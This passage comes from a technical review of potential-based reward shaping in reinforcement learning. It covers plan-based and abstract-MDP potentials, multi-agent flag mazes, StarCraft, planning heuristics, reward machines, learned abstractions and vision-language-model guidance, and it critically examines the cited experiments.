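DynaQ did much better, collecting an average of 5.4 flags without any shaping, because simulation can spread a rare success through the value table without the agent having to repeat it many times. It learned even faster with each of the plan-based, composed and abstract-value potentials. With the plan-based and composed potentials, it collected all six flags in all ten runs.

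The study supports plan-based shaping most clearly for learners like SARSA, which learn little from each success. For DynaQ, the plan added about half a flag on average. Ten runs is also a small sample for a method that sometimes fails, as plan-based SARSA did.

### One rising path or many

The abstract values did surprisingly badly, given that V̄ contains everything in the plan and more. Grzes and Kudenko blame the extra information. V̄ guides the agent towards the goal from every abstract state, so it rises along many paths, whereas the plan-based potential rises along only one. In their view, the agent with abstract values tries many promising routes and learns none of them well, while the short route through room D becomes established as the best.

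The two potentials differ if the agent collects flag D first. Suppose it goes from hall A into room D at the start and picks up the flag. V̄ rises because the agent now needs one flag fewer. The plan-based potential stays at 0 because only the last plan state includes flag D. The agent cannot put the flag back, so this potential will not rise until the agent has all six flags and is back in room D. Abstract values would still guide it to the remaining five.

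Grzes and Kudenko counted how often the agent entered each abstract state during the first 50 episodes of a run with SARSA. The agent with the plan entered 106 different abstract states and 3,141 ground states, compared with 202 and 6,876 for the agent with abstract values. The agent with the plan most often entered states on the plan and next to it, while the agent with abstract values seldom visited the states on the best route.

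These counts come from one run of one algorithm in one maze. Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, repeated the comparison of potentials with a more optimistic form of exploration, but the histogram in his thesis is also from one run. The DynaQ results fit the explanation, because dividing exploration between routes should slow a learner less if it spreads rewards quickly, but they would also fit most other explanations for slow learning.

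One such explanation is the scale of the abstract values. Grzes and Kudenko set the values of neighbouring abstract states one apart, which over sixteen steps requires large values and an abstract discount close to 1. They don't report their goal reward or discount, but a goal reward of 100 and an abstract discount of 0.99 would give values from 86 at the start to 100 beside the goal.

With these values, the agent loses 0.86 on every move within hall A and earns 0.99 × 86.9 − 86.0 ≈ 0 for stepping into hall B. The agent with the plan loses nothing when it moves around hall A and earns 0.99 for entering hall B. As in the corridor, losing reward on each move turns the first agent towards moves it hasn't tried, so it would visit many abstract states even if the potential rose along a single path.

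Later work in the same maze also suggests that the settings matter. Efthymiadis tried abstract discounts of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and found that 0.9 performed significantly better than the others. With that setting, his agents learned about as well from abstract values as from plans when both methods could correct errors in their initial knowledge. But his learners also differed from those of 2008 in other ways, including their use of eligibility traces, which let one reward update several earlier moves at once. This may help an agent that follows many routes, so it is unclear which change explains the similar performance.

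Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, even count the many rising paths as an advantage. An agent shaped by a plan loses its guidance when it reaches a step it cannot carry out, while an agent with abstract values can always follow another rising path. In their experiments, including nonexistent flags in the designer's knowledge hurt the agent with the plan but not the one with abstract values.

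The 2008 experiment therefore shows that abstract values can do much worse than a plan with the same knowledge, but the cause remains uncertain. As a remedy, Grzes and Kudenko suggest extracting the best path from V̄, numbering its states, and using them with the *last* and *Max* rule. This would test their explanation too, because the disadvantage should disappear if they are right. But the new potential would also start from zero, so a fair test would have to keep the scale the same. They report no experiment of this kind.

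### Costs of actions and numbers of states

The choice between the two methods also depends on whether the designer needs to account for how long actions take. Most STRIPS planners look for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal and ignore the duration of each action. Suppose one route goes through three large rooms and takes 45 moves, while another goes through four small rooms and takes 20. A planner that minimizes the number of actions picks the route with 45 moves. In an abstract MDP, the designer can give each action a penalty or discount that reflects its duration, and value iteration then finds the faster route. Grzes and Kudenko acknowledge this advantage of abstract MDPs and say it is harder to achieve with STRIPS.

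Planners have an advantage over value iteration in large tasks. Value iteration works on a table of all abstract states, and each extra flag doubles the table. The seven areas would have 28,672 abstract states with twelve flags and more than seven million with twenty. The planner still uses the same two operators and a slightly longer list of facts, without writing out the whole table. Its search may still take a long time, but planners can solve many problems whose states would not fit in a table. The agent then needs only the states of the finished plan and the entries of *Max* for states it has visited.

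### Several agents with plans

Devlin and Kudenko extended plan-based shaping to a maze where two agents collect the flags together. One starts in hall A and the other in room E. Each agent leaves the maze when it reaches the exit, and the episode ends when both have left. Each then receives 100 for every flag that either collected, so the maximum is 600. Each agent observes only its own position and the flags it has picked up.

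The experiment compared a joint plan with individual plans. A central planner writes the joint plan, in which agent 1 collects flags A and B, agent 2 collects F, E, C and D, and both finish in room D. Agent 1's part has nine steps, so its scaling factor is 600/9, or about 66.7. Without a central planner, each agent plans as if it were alone, so both plans include all six flags. These plans conflict because the agents can't both pick up the same flag.

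The agents learned using SARSA and eligibility traces, with their tables initialized to zero. Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 30 times and tested the differences for significance. Every kind of shaping they tried did better than no shaping. The agents with a joint plan significantly outperformed the rest and consistently collected all six flags.

With individual plans, agent 1 usually walked straight to the exit and agent 2 collected all the flags by itself. The team still earned 600, but it took longer, so the discounted reward was lower. Occasionally agent 1 took flag D on its way out, or more rarely D and A. These are the last flags on agent 2's route, so agent 1 was helping with the end of agent 2's plan and ignoring the beginning of its own.

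Shaping cannot rule out such an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko had proved earlier that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn at the same time, which is the counterpart of policy invariance for a single agent. But a task can have several equilibria, some worse than others, and the potentials influence which one the agents learn.

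They tried several ways to reduce the damage from conflicting plans. Rewarding each agent only for its own flags kept agent 1 in the game, but the team no longer collected all the flags. The agents followed their plans for two or three flags and then left, because they couldn't rely on the next flag to still be there.

Raising all starting values to 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more. Those with individual plans then sometimes divided the flags as a joint plan would. Their improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), and they still performed significantly worse than the agents with a joint plan. All agents also took longer to learn, and with twelve flags learning was so slow that Devlin and Kudenko completed only one run.

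The agents also received plans that overlapped less. Two plans of five flags each had four flags in common, while two plans of four flags each had only two in common. Fewer conflicts and later conflicts both made learning faster. With starting values of zero, fewer conflicts also improved the final result. But writing such plans requires coordinating the agents, which individual plans were meant to avoid.

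In the maze with twelve flags, adding a third agent worsened performance for agents without shaping and for all those whose potential included a count of flags. Agents with individual plans did about as well as they had in pairs. The third agent started in the middle of the maze, so most flags were now clearly closest to one agent, and the three usually divided the flags reasonably. The effect of conflicting plans therefore depends on the layout as well as on the number of agents.

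In the two-agent maze, Efthymiadis and colleagues gave each agent an abstract MDP that ignored the other agent, and the pair came close to the performance of agents with a joint plan. Agents with individual plans again fell well short, with one going to the exit and the other collecting the flags. When another agent has taken a flag, an agent with a plan cannot reach the next step in it, but V̄ still rises towards the remaining flags. The many paths along which V̄ rises seem to be an advantage in this setting.

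### A build order in StarCraft

Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2013), in *Using plan-based reward shaping to learn strategies in StarCraft*, applied the method, previously used in a maze, to the commercial strategy game StarCraft: Broodwar. Players collect two resources, minerals and gas, and spend them on buildings and units. The agent had to learn part of a known strategy for building a Battlecruiser, a powerful warship, as early as possible. Efthymiadis describes the design and results in his thesis.

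A state records the amounts of minerals and gas, grouped into intervals of 50 up to 400, along with the agent's relevant buildings and its number of workers. Two of the ten actions collect a resource, and the other eight build a worker, the Battlecruiser or one of six buildings. Completing the Battlecruiser gives a reward of 1,000 and ends the episode.

The plan comes from the advice of expert players and has seven steps: Barracks, Factory, Science Facility, Physics Lab, Starport, Control Tower, Battlecruiser. With the usual scaling, ω is 1000/7, or about 143. The plan doesn't specify how many workers to train. Training workers uses minerals but speeds up the collection of resources, so the agent has to find the best number by trial and error.

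Efthymiadis compared SARSA with and without this shaping over 500 games and repeated the experiment 30 times. Within the first 200 games, the agent with the plan got down to about 50 actions per game, while the agent without shaping still needed about 200 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 is worth about 600 after 50 actions and about 130 after 200.

The agent also improved on the simplest way of following the plan. Efthymiadis estimated that an agent that trained no extra workers would need 69 actions (62 to collect resources and seven to build) and earn a discounted reward of about 500. The shaped agent earned between 550 and 600, so it had learned something about workers that was not in the plan.

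The unshaped agent might have caught up eventually, but Efthymiadis estimates that it would have taken months to learn the best policy. One run of 500 games took 14 to 16 hours even at the highest game speed.

The experiment shows that a short plan can save a great deal of learning in a task much less regular than a maze, but it did not compare the plan-based potential with any other. A potential based on the number of required buildings already built would have been a useful comparison. In the flag maze, the agent can collect the flags in any order, so the plan adds information that a count lacks. In StarCraft, many buildings are prerequisites for others, and to the extent that the game enforces the order, the count rises with the plan step. The agent might then have learned as quickly from the count, without a planner.

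## What if the symbolic description gives a distance to the goal from every state?

A plan covers only the states along one route, so plan-based shaping needs an extra rule for an agent that leaves that route. A program can instead use the plan's operators to estimate how many actions are needed to reach the goal from any set of facts. The negative of this estimate is a potential for every abstract state. Planners already compute such estimates, known as heuristics, to decide which states to search next.

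### Ignoring what actions undo

Finding the exact number of remaining actions would mean solving the planning problem again from each state, so heuristics estimate it from an easier problem. A common simplification, the delete relaxation, keeps each action's preconditions and the facts it makes true, but no longer lets the action make any facts false. A robot that moves from room A to room B then counts as being in both rooms and never has to move back to A.

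Even the shortest relaxed plan can be hard to find. Two standard heuristics approximate its length:

- **h-add** gives each fact a cost. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact costs 1 for the cheapest action that achieves it, plus the costs of that action's preconditions. The heuristic is the sum over all the facts in the goal.
- **h-FF** uses the same costs to pick the cheapest actions, but collects them in one set and counts each action once.

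Suppose the flag in the four-room maze is in the dead-end room D and the goal is "robot in C, flag taken". From A, reaching "robot in B" takes 1 action, and reaching "robot in C" or "robot in D" takes 2. Taking the flag requires being in D, so "flag taken" takes 1 + 2 = 3 actions, and h-add is 2 + 3 = 5. h-add counts MOVE(A, B) twice because both goal facts depend on it. h-FF counts it once and gives 4.

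| Robot's room | Flag taken | True number of actions | h-add | h-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | no | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | no | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | no | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

h-add is right in room A only because two errors cancel: it counts one move twice and omits the walk back from D. Room B shows a worse problem. The robot should go to D for the flag, but both heuristics are 3 in B, C and D alike, so the potential does not favour D over C.

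### Learning only the correction

Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, used both heuristics as potentials. Their learner receives −1 per action until it reaches the goal. Using −h(s) directly as the potential has two faults. Some heuristics return infinity when the goal is unreachable, which breaks neural network training. Heuristics also count actions without discounting them. With a discount of 0.99, a state 100 actions from the goal has an optimal value of about −63, so −h(s) would be off by about 37 even with a perfect heuristic.

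They therefore discount the heuristic as well:

Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^h(s)) / (1 − γ)

If h is exact, this potential equals V*. Otherwise the network has to learn the difference V* − Φ, which is the heuristic's error. In the maze, with a discount close to 1, this difference is about −2 in room C without the flag and 0 in room D.

Discounting made little practical difference in their experiments, where γ was 0.999999. It changes a heuristic value of 40, the length of the longest episode they allowed, to 39.999. A dead end's potential is finite at this discount, but it is minus one million.

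Gehring and colleagues ran experiments in eight domains from planning competitions, including stacking blocks, ferrying cars and delivering packages. They trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In the blocks domain, training problems had two to six blocks and test problems had ten to fifty. At test time, a search program used the network's value, with the heuristic added back, to always continue from the state estimated to be closest to the goal. Each search could evaluate at most 100,000 states. The table shows how many test problems the search solved, averaged over twenty training runs for the learned versions.

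| Domain (problems) | Learned, no shaping | h-add alone | Learned with h-add | h-FF alone | Learned with h-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (250) | 73.1 | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 40.4 | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 |
| Gripper (250) | 47.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Logistics (250) | 0 | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 |
| Miconic (442) | 143.3 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 440.8 |
| Parking (700) | 0.9 | 607 | 619 | 700 | 696.9 |
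| Satellite (250) | 26.5 | 249 | 233.3 | 222 | 163.2 |
| Visitall (252) | 207.6 | 252 | 251.9 | 252 | 252 |

Learning with shaping beat learning without it in every domain. It is less clear whether learning improved on the heuristic. It helped in blocks with both heuristics, and in ferry and parking with h-add. Gehring and colleagues name logistics as the exception, but the number of problems solved in satellite with h-FF also fell, from 222 to 163, and the best of the twenty networks solved only 205. A network that had learned no correction would have matched the heuristic, so the learned corrections made the results worse in these cases. One likely reason is that the test problems were much larger than the training problems. The logistics networks trained on problems with 5 to 13 objects and were tested on problems with 32 to 96.

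The number of times the learner reached a goal during training doesn't depend on this jump, so it is better evidence of the shaping's own effect. In logistics it rose from 93 without shaping to 502 with h-add and 488 with h-FF, and in ferry from 516 to more than 940 with either. Only h-add in visitall showed no gain, with 198 goals against 211 without shaping.

### Paying for the exact distance

In *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) based the potential on the length of an actual solution instead of an estimate. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner. A search program solves the puzzle from the current state, and the potential is minus the number of steps in the solution.

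On 100 puzzles with one box, the shaped learner was about four times as fast as the unshaped one. With two or three boxes, it learned to solve the given puzzles within 50,000 steps, while the unshaped learner solved only about 20 per cent of them. The search program had already solved all these puzzles, so the benefit of training is a single network that chooses moves from the screen image without searching. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails on harder puzzles, where the search takes too long.

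If a move makes the puzzle unsolvable, the agent receives a penalty equal to the current distance plus one, and shaping then stops. This penalty is not a difference of potentials, so the guarantee of policy invariance does not cover it.

### Progress through a task automaton

A designer who cannot list operators may still be able to write down the stages of the task. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks these stages and determines the reward. For "fetch the key, then open the door", it has three states: *no key*, *has key* and *done*. A detector reports events such as "at the key" and "at the door". The event "at the key" moves the machine from *no key* to *has key*. The event "at the door" moves it from *has key* to *done* with a reward of 1, but has no effect if the agent doesn't have the key.

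The agent's position alone does not determine this reward, because the same step to the door earns 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so the ground state must also include the machine's state. The mapping f discards the position and keeps the machine's state, so the machine serves as a very small abstract MDP.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, ran value iteration over the machine's states and used the resulting values for shaping. The calculation treats every transition as an action the agent can choose and that always succeeds. With an abstract discount of 0.9, V̄ is 1 in *has key*, 0.9 in *no key* and 0 in *done*. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that the method works only for simple machines, because it uses no information about the ground states and actions.

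*Reward Machines* uses the negated values as the potential and says that this draws the agent towards completing the task. But with the usual shaping formula and a single reward at the end, negating the values draws the agent away from completion. The next table uses a ground discount of 0.99 and includes the task's own reward.

| Move | Total reward with Φ = V̄ | Total reward with Φ = −V̄ |
|---|---|---|
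| Any move without the key | −0.009 | 0.009 |
| Picking up the key | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Any move with the key | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Opening the door | 0 | 2 |

Negation doubles the reward for opening the door, but the agent loses reward when it picks up the key and gains a little whenever it wanders. The optimal policy is the same in both columns, but the unnegated values are the better guide for a task of this kind.

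On a two-step task, these values rank the states as a plan would. If the agent can collect coffee and mail in either order before going to the office, the machine has a branch for each order, and V̄ rises along both, as it did along many paths in the flag maze. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the shaping rule stays fixed during the episode and only the state it applies to changes. Fetching the key changes the potential of every position, but the ordinary guarantee still holds because the machine's state is part of the ground state.

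### When the detector makes mistakes

A robot's sensors may report a key that isn't there. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, let the agent keep a probability for each machine state and average the potential over them:

Φ̃ = Σ b(u)Φ(u)

Here b(u) is the agent's belief that the machine is in state u. An earlier paper, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), uses the same averaging.

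An agent can remain unsure after a positive reading from an accurate sensor. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not there is coffee. Because so few cells have coffee, many positive readings are false, and the probability of coffee after one is only about 0.65. If a positive reading from a key sensor were equally uncertain, the potential after it would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.965, and the agent would receive a shaping reward of about 0.055 instead of 0.09.

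The belief update treats each reading as new evidence, even if the agent hasn't moved. In the coffee example, two more readings in the same cell raise the belief from 0.65 to 0.96. If the belief in *has key* rose in the same way, the averaged potential would go from 0.965 to about 0.996, and the agent would earn a little extra reward by standing still. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings inflate the beliefs but saw little practical effect.

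Their agents also had to learn the machine. The tests used three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world where the agent must touch moving balls of certain colours. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, and a detection was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. The agents eventually did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, except when they had to visit four places in order with a detection probability of 0.8, where one difficult run lowered the average. A method that learns machines but doesn't account for noise did much worse once the sensors were unreliable. A network with memory but no machine failed all three office tasks.

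These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the potential, because all the agents with beliefs received shaping. Parac and colleagues switched shaping off only in the coffee task, the easiest of the office tasks. Without shaping, the agents learned more slowly and had slightly lower final returns at every noise level.

Their potential also differs from Camacho's. It is the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path to completion, so it rises by one with each stage, like an unscaled plan step. A state of permanent failure is infinitely far from completion, and in practice they replace that infinite distance with a large number. If that number were 1,000, a one per cent belief that the task had permanently failed would lower the potential by about ten, far more than the one gained by completing a stage.

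### What the symbols leave out

Like a plan, both constructions count symbolic steps, however many moves each step takes. If the maze contained two keys, one three moves away and the other sixty, the machine would make the same transition for either, with the same reward. The potential is also constant between events, so the agent in the office grid can't use it to work out which way the coffee is. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) addresses this by adding numeric features, such as the remaining distance to each subgoal, and using them to shape the reward, but someone has to supply those distances.

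Obstacles that the symbolic description leaves out have no effect on the potential either. If rubble blocks the doorway between B and D but the two are still listed as adjoining rooms, h-FF counts the move between them as a single action. The key-and-door machine still gives *no key* a value of 0.9 even if the key is behind a wall the agent can't pass.

The opposite error is possible too. Parac and colleagues' example coffee machine has a transition straight from the start to completion, for when the coffee and the office are in the same cell. On a map where they are apart, the agent can never make this transition, but it still counts as the shortest path. The start and the state with coffee in hand are therefore both one step from completion, and both have a potential of 3. Fetching the coffee then earns no more than any other move. Value iteration would also give the two states equal values.

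The experiments on planning problems and Sokoban do not test how much these omissions matter, because in both the symbolic description was the complete task. Every action counted as one step, and the description left out no walls or distances. Gehring and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Grounds and Kudenko (2005), in which a planner handled the upper level of a navigation task and its plans shaped the rewards of a learner that handled the low-level movement.

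## Can the abstraction be learned or generated instead of written by hand?

A designer who writes an abstraction by hand supplies both the mapping f, which groups states, and the abstract MDP. If the designer supplies only the grouping, the agent can learn the value of each group while it learns the task. A program can also generate the grouping, or skip it and use a pretrained model to predict which of two states is closer to the goal.

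### Learning coarse and fine values together

Marthi's agent samples the abstract model before it receives shaping rewards, whereas multigrid shaping has no separate sampling phase. Grześ and Kudenko first published this method in 2008 and describe the full version in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (2010). The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) for the ground states and a coarser table V(z) for the abstract states. Both start at zero and learn from the same moves, and the coarse table serves as the potential, so Φ(s) = V(f(s)).

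The method suits tasks with continuous variables such as position and speed. The designer already has to divide these into intervals to use a table, and wider intervals give the abstract states. The mapping f therefore needs no further knowledge of the task.

The program updates the coarse table only when the agent enters a different abstract state or receives a reward. It counts the moves t since the last update, and then sets

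V(z) ← V(z) + αᵥ[rᵥ + γᵗV(z') − V(z)]

where αᵥ is the learning rate of the coarse table and rᵥ is the reward passed to it. On every move, the agent receives the shaping reward γV(z') − V(z), and the fine table gets the usual SARSA update.

The exponent t removes the need to choose an abstract discount. The factor is about 0.904 if the agent walks straight through room B of the corridor, which is correct for a ten-cell room, but only 0.547 if it wanders around B for sixty moves. The update also has no maximum over actions, so V(z) estimates the value of the agent's current policy, whereas V̄ is the value of the best policy.

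Suppose the agent walks straight down the corridor in every episode and αᵥ is 0.1. The first success raises V(C) to 0.1. In the second episode V(B) rises to about 0.009, and in the third V(A) rises to about 0.0008. The first room's value therefore changes, though only slightly, after three episodes, while SARSA without shaping needs thirty to change its estimate in the first cell.

The order of the steps causes a small discrepancy. In the first episode the agent enters C when V(C) is 0. When it reaches the goal, the program raises V(C) to 0.1 before it calculates the shaping reward, so the agent loses 0.1 that it never gained. Such discrepancies shrink as the values in the coarse table settle, but the proof of policy invariance for changing potentials does not account for them.

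Grześ and Kudenko tested the method on Mountain Car, where a weak car in a valley has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. In their version, the car receives a reward of 1 at the top of the right-hand hill and −1 at the top of the left-hand hill. They passed only the positive reward to the coarse table. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Fine grid (position × velocity) | Fine states per coarse state | Episodes | Total reward, SARSA | Total reward with multigrid shaping |
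|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 8 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | 20 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the size of the problem, from 1.7 to 4.8 times the reward of plain SARSA. But even the shaped agent averaged only about 0.15 per episode on the finest grid, out of a possible 1. This is partly because the agents began with a 30 per cent chance of taking a random action.

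### Starting from a map without walls

*Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) develops a variant for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the ground MDP and plans with it. R-max treats any action it has tried fewer than m times in a state as leading to the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards those actions. After m tries, it uses the observed outcomes instead and plans again.

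R-max has a proven limit on the number of poor moves it makes. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov showed in 2008 that this limit still holds under shaping if the potential is admissible, meaning that Φ(s) is never below the highest true action value in s.

The free-space assumption provides such a potential. The program builds a model with the same states as the ground MDP, so the mapping f leaves each state unchanged. The model has no walls, and every action always has its most likely outcome. Value iteration on this model gives the first potential.

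Suppose each move gives a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal gives 1, and there is no discounting. A cell twenty moves from the goal on the map without walls has a potential of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Walls and slips can only lengthen the path, so the cell's true value is at most 0.8. The true value could be higher than the potential in a task where an unlikely outcome of some action is a shortcut.

The agent's experience then corrects the model. Each expected outcome starts with a count of 1, and every move adds 1 to the count of whatever happened. If the agent tries to go up twice and slips sideways both times, the modeled probability of going up is one third, even if the true probability is 0.8. The potential may then be too low. To prevent this, the program waits until exploration has settled and a set number of episodes have passed without another action reaching m tries. For each action still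 short of m tries, it then adds the number of missing tries to the expected outcome's count.

Grześ and Kudenko tested four versions of R-max in a maze where an action has its intended effect 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to one side. They set m to 5 and averaged the results over 30 runs of 1,500 episodes each. R-max without shaping learned most slowly. A potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal improved it considerably. The uncorrected free-space model did just as well, and the two curves overlapped after about 50 episodes. Correcting the model during learning worked better than either. All four versions reached the same final performance.

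The agent knew the rewards in advance, including the position of the goal, so the experiment shows how much such an agent can gain from learning where the walls are.

### Cutting the state space into equal blocks

Multigrid shaping works less well with deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network in place of the Q-table. The network generalises across similar states, so it can learn about a whole region from a few visits. The coarse table still needs many visits to each abstract state. With αᵥ = 0.1, ten updates move an abstract state's value only 65 per cent of the way to a fixed target.

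*Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* replaces these gradual updates with planning. The program divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals, and every combination of intervals becomes an abstract state. In Mountain Car, fifty intervals each for position and velocity give 2,500 abstract states. The designer chooses the number of intervals, sets limits for any variable that has none, and marks the abstract states that contain the goal.

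The agent then explores for several hundred episodes without training its network. It usually picks the action it has tried least often in its current region. These regions are larger than the blocks (25 in Mountain Car), which encourages the agent to travel further. Whenever the agent crosses from one block to another, the program records an abstract action that always succeeds and costs 1. Value iteration on these records gives a V̄ roughly equal to minus the number of crossings to the nearest goal block.

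One observation is enough to add a crossing to the model, so a lucky crossing counts as much as a reliable one. Burden and Kudenko consider this acceptable because the agent never chooses an abstract action. It only receives a shaping reward for crossings that have already happened.

The first attempt used the average reward observed during each crossing instead of a fixed penalty. This worked in Mountain Car but not in Puddle World, where the agent has to reach a corner and loses extra reward for moving through a puddle. Many exploratory crossings are clumsy, so the average is lower than the reward for a good crossing. The fixed penalty doesn't account for the puddle, so the agent has to learn to avoid it from the ground rewards.

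Their program gives shaping rewards only for moves between blocks, although the usual formula also applies to moves within a block. With a potential of −30 and a discount of 0.99, each move within a block would earn 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3. Leaving these rewards out means the agent isn't rewarded for staying put, but the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly along a run, so policy invariance is not strictly guaranteed.

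Burden and Kudenko compared DQN without shaping, with multigrid shaping and with shaping from uniform blocks. They tested each in Mountain Car, Puddle World and Catcher, a game in which the agent moves a bar to catch falling squares. They divided Catcher's four-variable state space into 40,000 blocks. Uniform blocks gave the best results in all three environments, by a significant margin. Multigrid shaping helped slightly in Puddle World and Catcher but slowed learning in Mountain Car.

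The plots show reward against computing time, which makes the exploration phase look short because episodes run quickly when the network isn't training. But in Mountain Car and Puddle World, the agent used as many episodes for exploring as for learning, so on a physical robot exploration could take about half the total time. Burden and Kudenko report similar results when they compare by episodes and adjust for the exploration phase, but they do not show those results.

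The number of blocks also grows exponentially with the number of variables. The state of a simulated robot arm may have 18 variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ blocks.

### Asking a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to compare states from their images, without blocks or an abstract MDP. The prompt contains two images from the agent's experience and a goal such as "Open a drawer." The model should describe what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then answer 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.

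Querying the model for every state would be too expensive, so a smaller network learns from its answers. This network gives each image a score ρ. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability of preferring image i to image j,

e^ρ(i) / (e^ρ(i) + e^ρ(j)),

matches the answers as well as possible. The potential squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−ρ(s)))

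For example, scores of 0 and 1 give a 73 per cent probability of preferring the second image, and potentials of 0.45 and 0.66. With a discount of 0.99, moving from the first state to the second earns a shaping reward of about 0.20. The potential is zero in terminal states, and the limit of 0.9 keeps it below the goal reward of 1 in all other states. An agent that reaches the goal therefore still receives at least 0.1 for its last move, whereas the agent in the corridor received nothing.

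The potential improves during training. Every 4,000 steps, the program requests answers for 20 new pairs of images, trains the scoring network further, and recalculates the shaping rewards of its stored moves. This comes to about 5,000 answers over a million steps. Later pairs can include states closer to the goal because the agent gets further as it trains. Five pairs per round gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

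Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks with a simulated robot arm, four on a tabletop and three in a kitchen. The agent received a reward only while the object was in its goal position. They used small models, with 16 billion parameters for the tabletop and 8 billion for the kitchen, and ran each task five times. To measure accuracy, they collected 100 images per task and asked the models about every pair in both orders, including each image paired with itself.

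| Task | Correct answers | Answers preferring the second image | Learning compared with no shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% | Faster |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | 56% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% | Much faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% | Much faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% | Slightly faster |

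Without shaping, many runs never reached the goal. With the potential, every run on the button and window tasks came close to the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task, the agent learned faster than with a reward that experts had designed by hand. Progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable despite the more accurate answers, probably because the arm there is harder to control. Müller and Kudenko also used the scores directly as extra rewards instead of as a potential. This worked about as well for the window and microwave, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks.

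Accuracy in the window task was 54.7 per cent, only slightly above the 49.5 per cent that always choosing the same position would give. Most of the errors come from the model's habit of choosing the second image. If it does so in both orders, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and the two cancel out in training. Most answers were uninformative in this way. The model chose the first image only 639 times, so it can have chosen the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images. The overall accuracy is possible only if more than 90 per cent of these consistent choices were correct.

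The higher accuracy in the kitchen may be due to the prompt as well as the different model. Müller and Kudenko prompted the model to judge the object's state first and then the gripper's distance, which is also how they defined a correct answer. They had to write this rule by hand, along with clearer descriptions of two of the goals.

To test the effect of errors directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers on the door task with correct ones, then reversed a set share of them, picked at random. Learning improved clearly once at least 60 per cent of the answers were correct. When most were wrong, the potential was higher in states further from the goal, and agents at first tended to do worse than without shaping. But even when every answer was wrong, agents still learned the task and eventually outperformed the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards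 made the agents explore more. Some of the benefit in the other tasks may have the same cause, and a comparison with a random potential could test this.

### Rewards the agent has not found

A potential learned only from the agent's own rewards cannot help the agent find its first reward. In multigrid shaping, every coarse value stays at zero until then, so every shaping reward is zero too. An agent that moves at random in the corridor therefore takes just as long to first reach the goal with multigrid shaping as without it. The Mountain Car experiment reduced this problem by starting episodes at random positions, some close to the goal.

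A small reward found early could make the problem worse. In the flag maze, a multigrid agent that began by taking flag D and leaving, as SARSA did without shaping, would learn high values along this route. The shaping rewards would then draw it back to the route before it had found the other flags.

The circularity is clearest when the agent uses its own value estimate as the potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) do this, prove convergence in the tabular case, and report faster training on Atari games. Since the shaped optimal values are V* − Φ, an agent that uses its own estimate of them as Φ can settle only at V*/2. The potential adds no information about the task, so any gain in speed must come from how the estimates change during learning.

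Proofs for tables also do not settle what happens with neural networks, as *A Unified Framework* points out. Three features of methods such as DQN complicate the feedback between values and potential:

- An update to a network changes the estimates for many states at once, and so changes their potentials as well.
- DQN calculates its learning targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, so the values and the potential may come from different stages of training.
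- The agent learns repeatedly from stored moves, whose shaping rewards may come from an outdated potential. Recalculating them keeps them current, but it also changes the values that the network is trying to learn.

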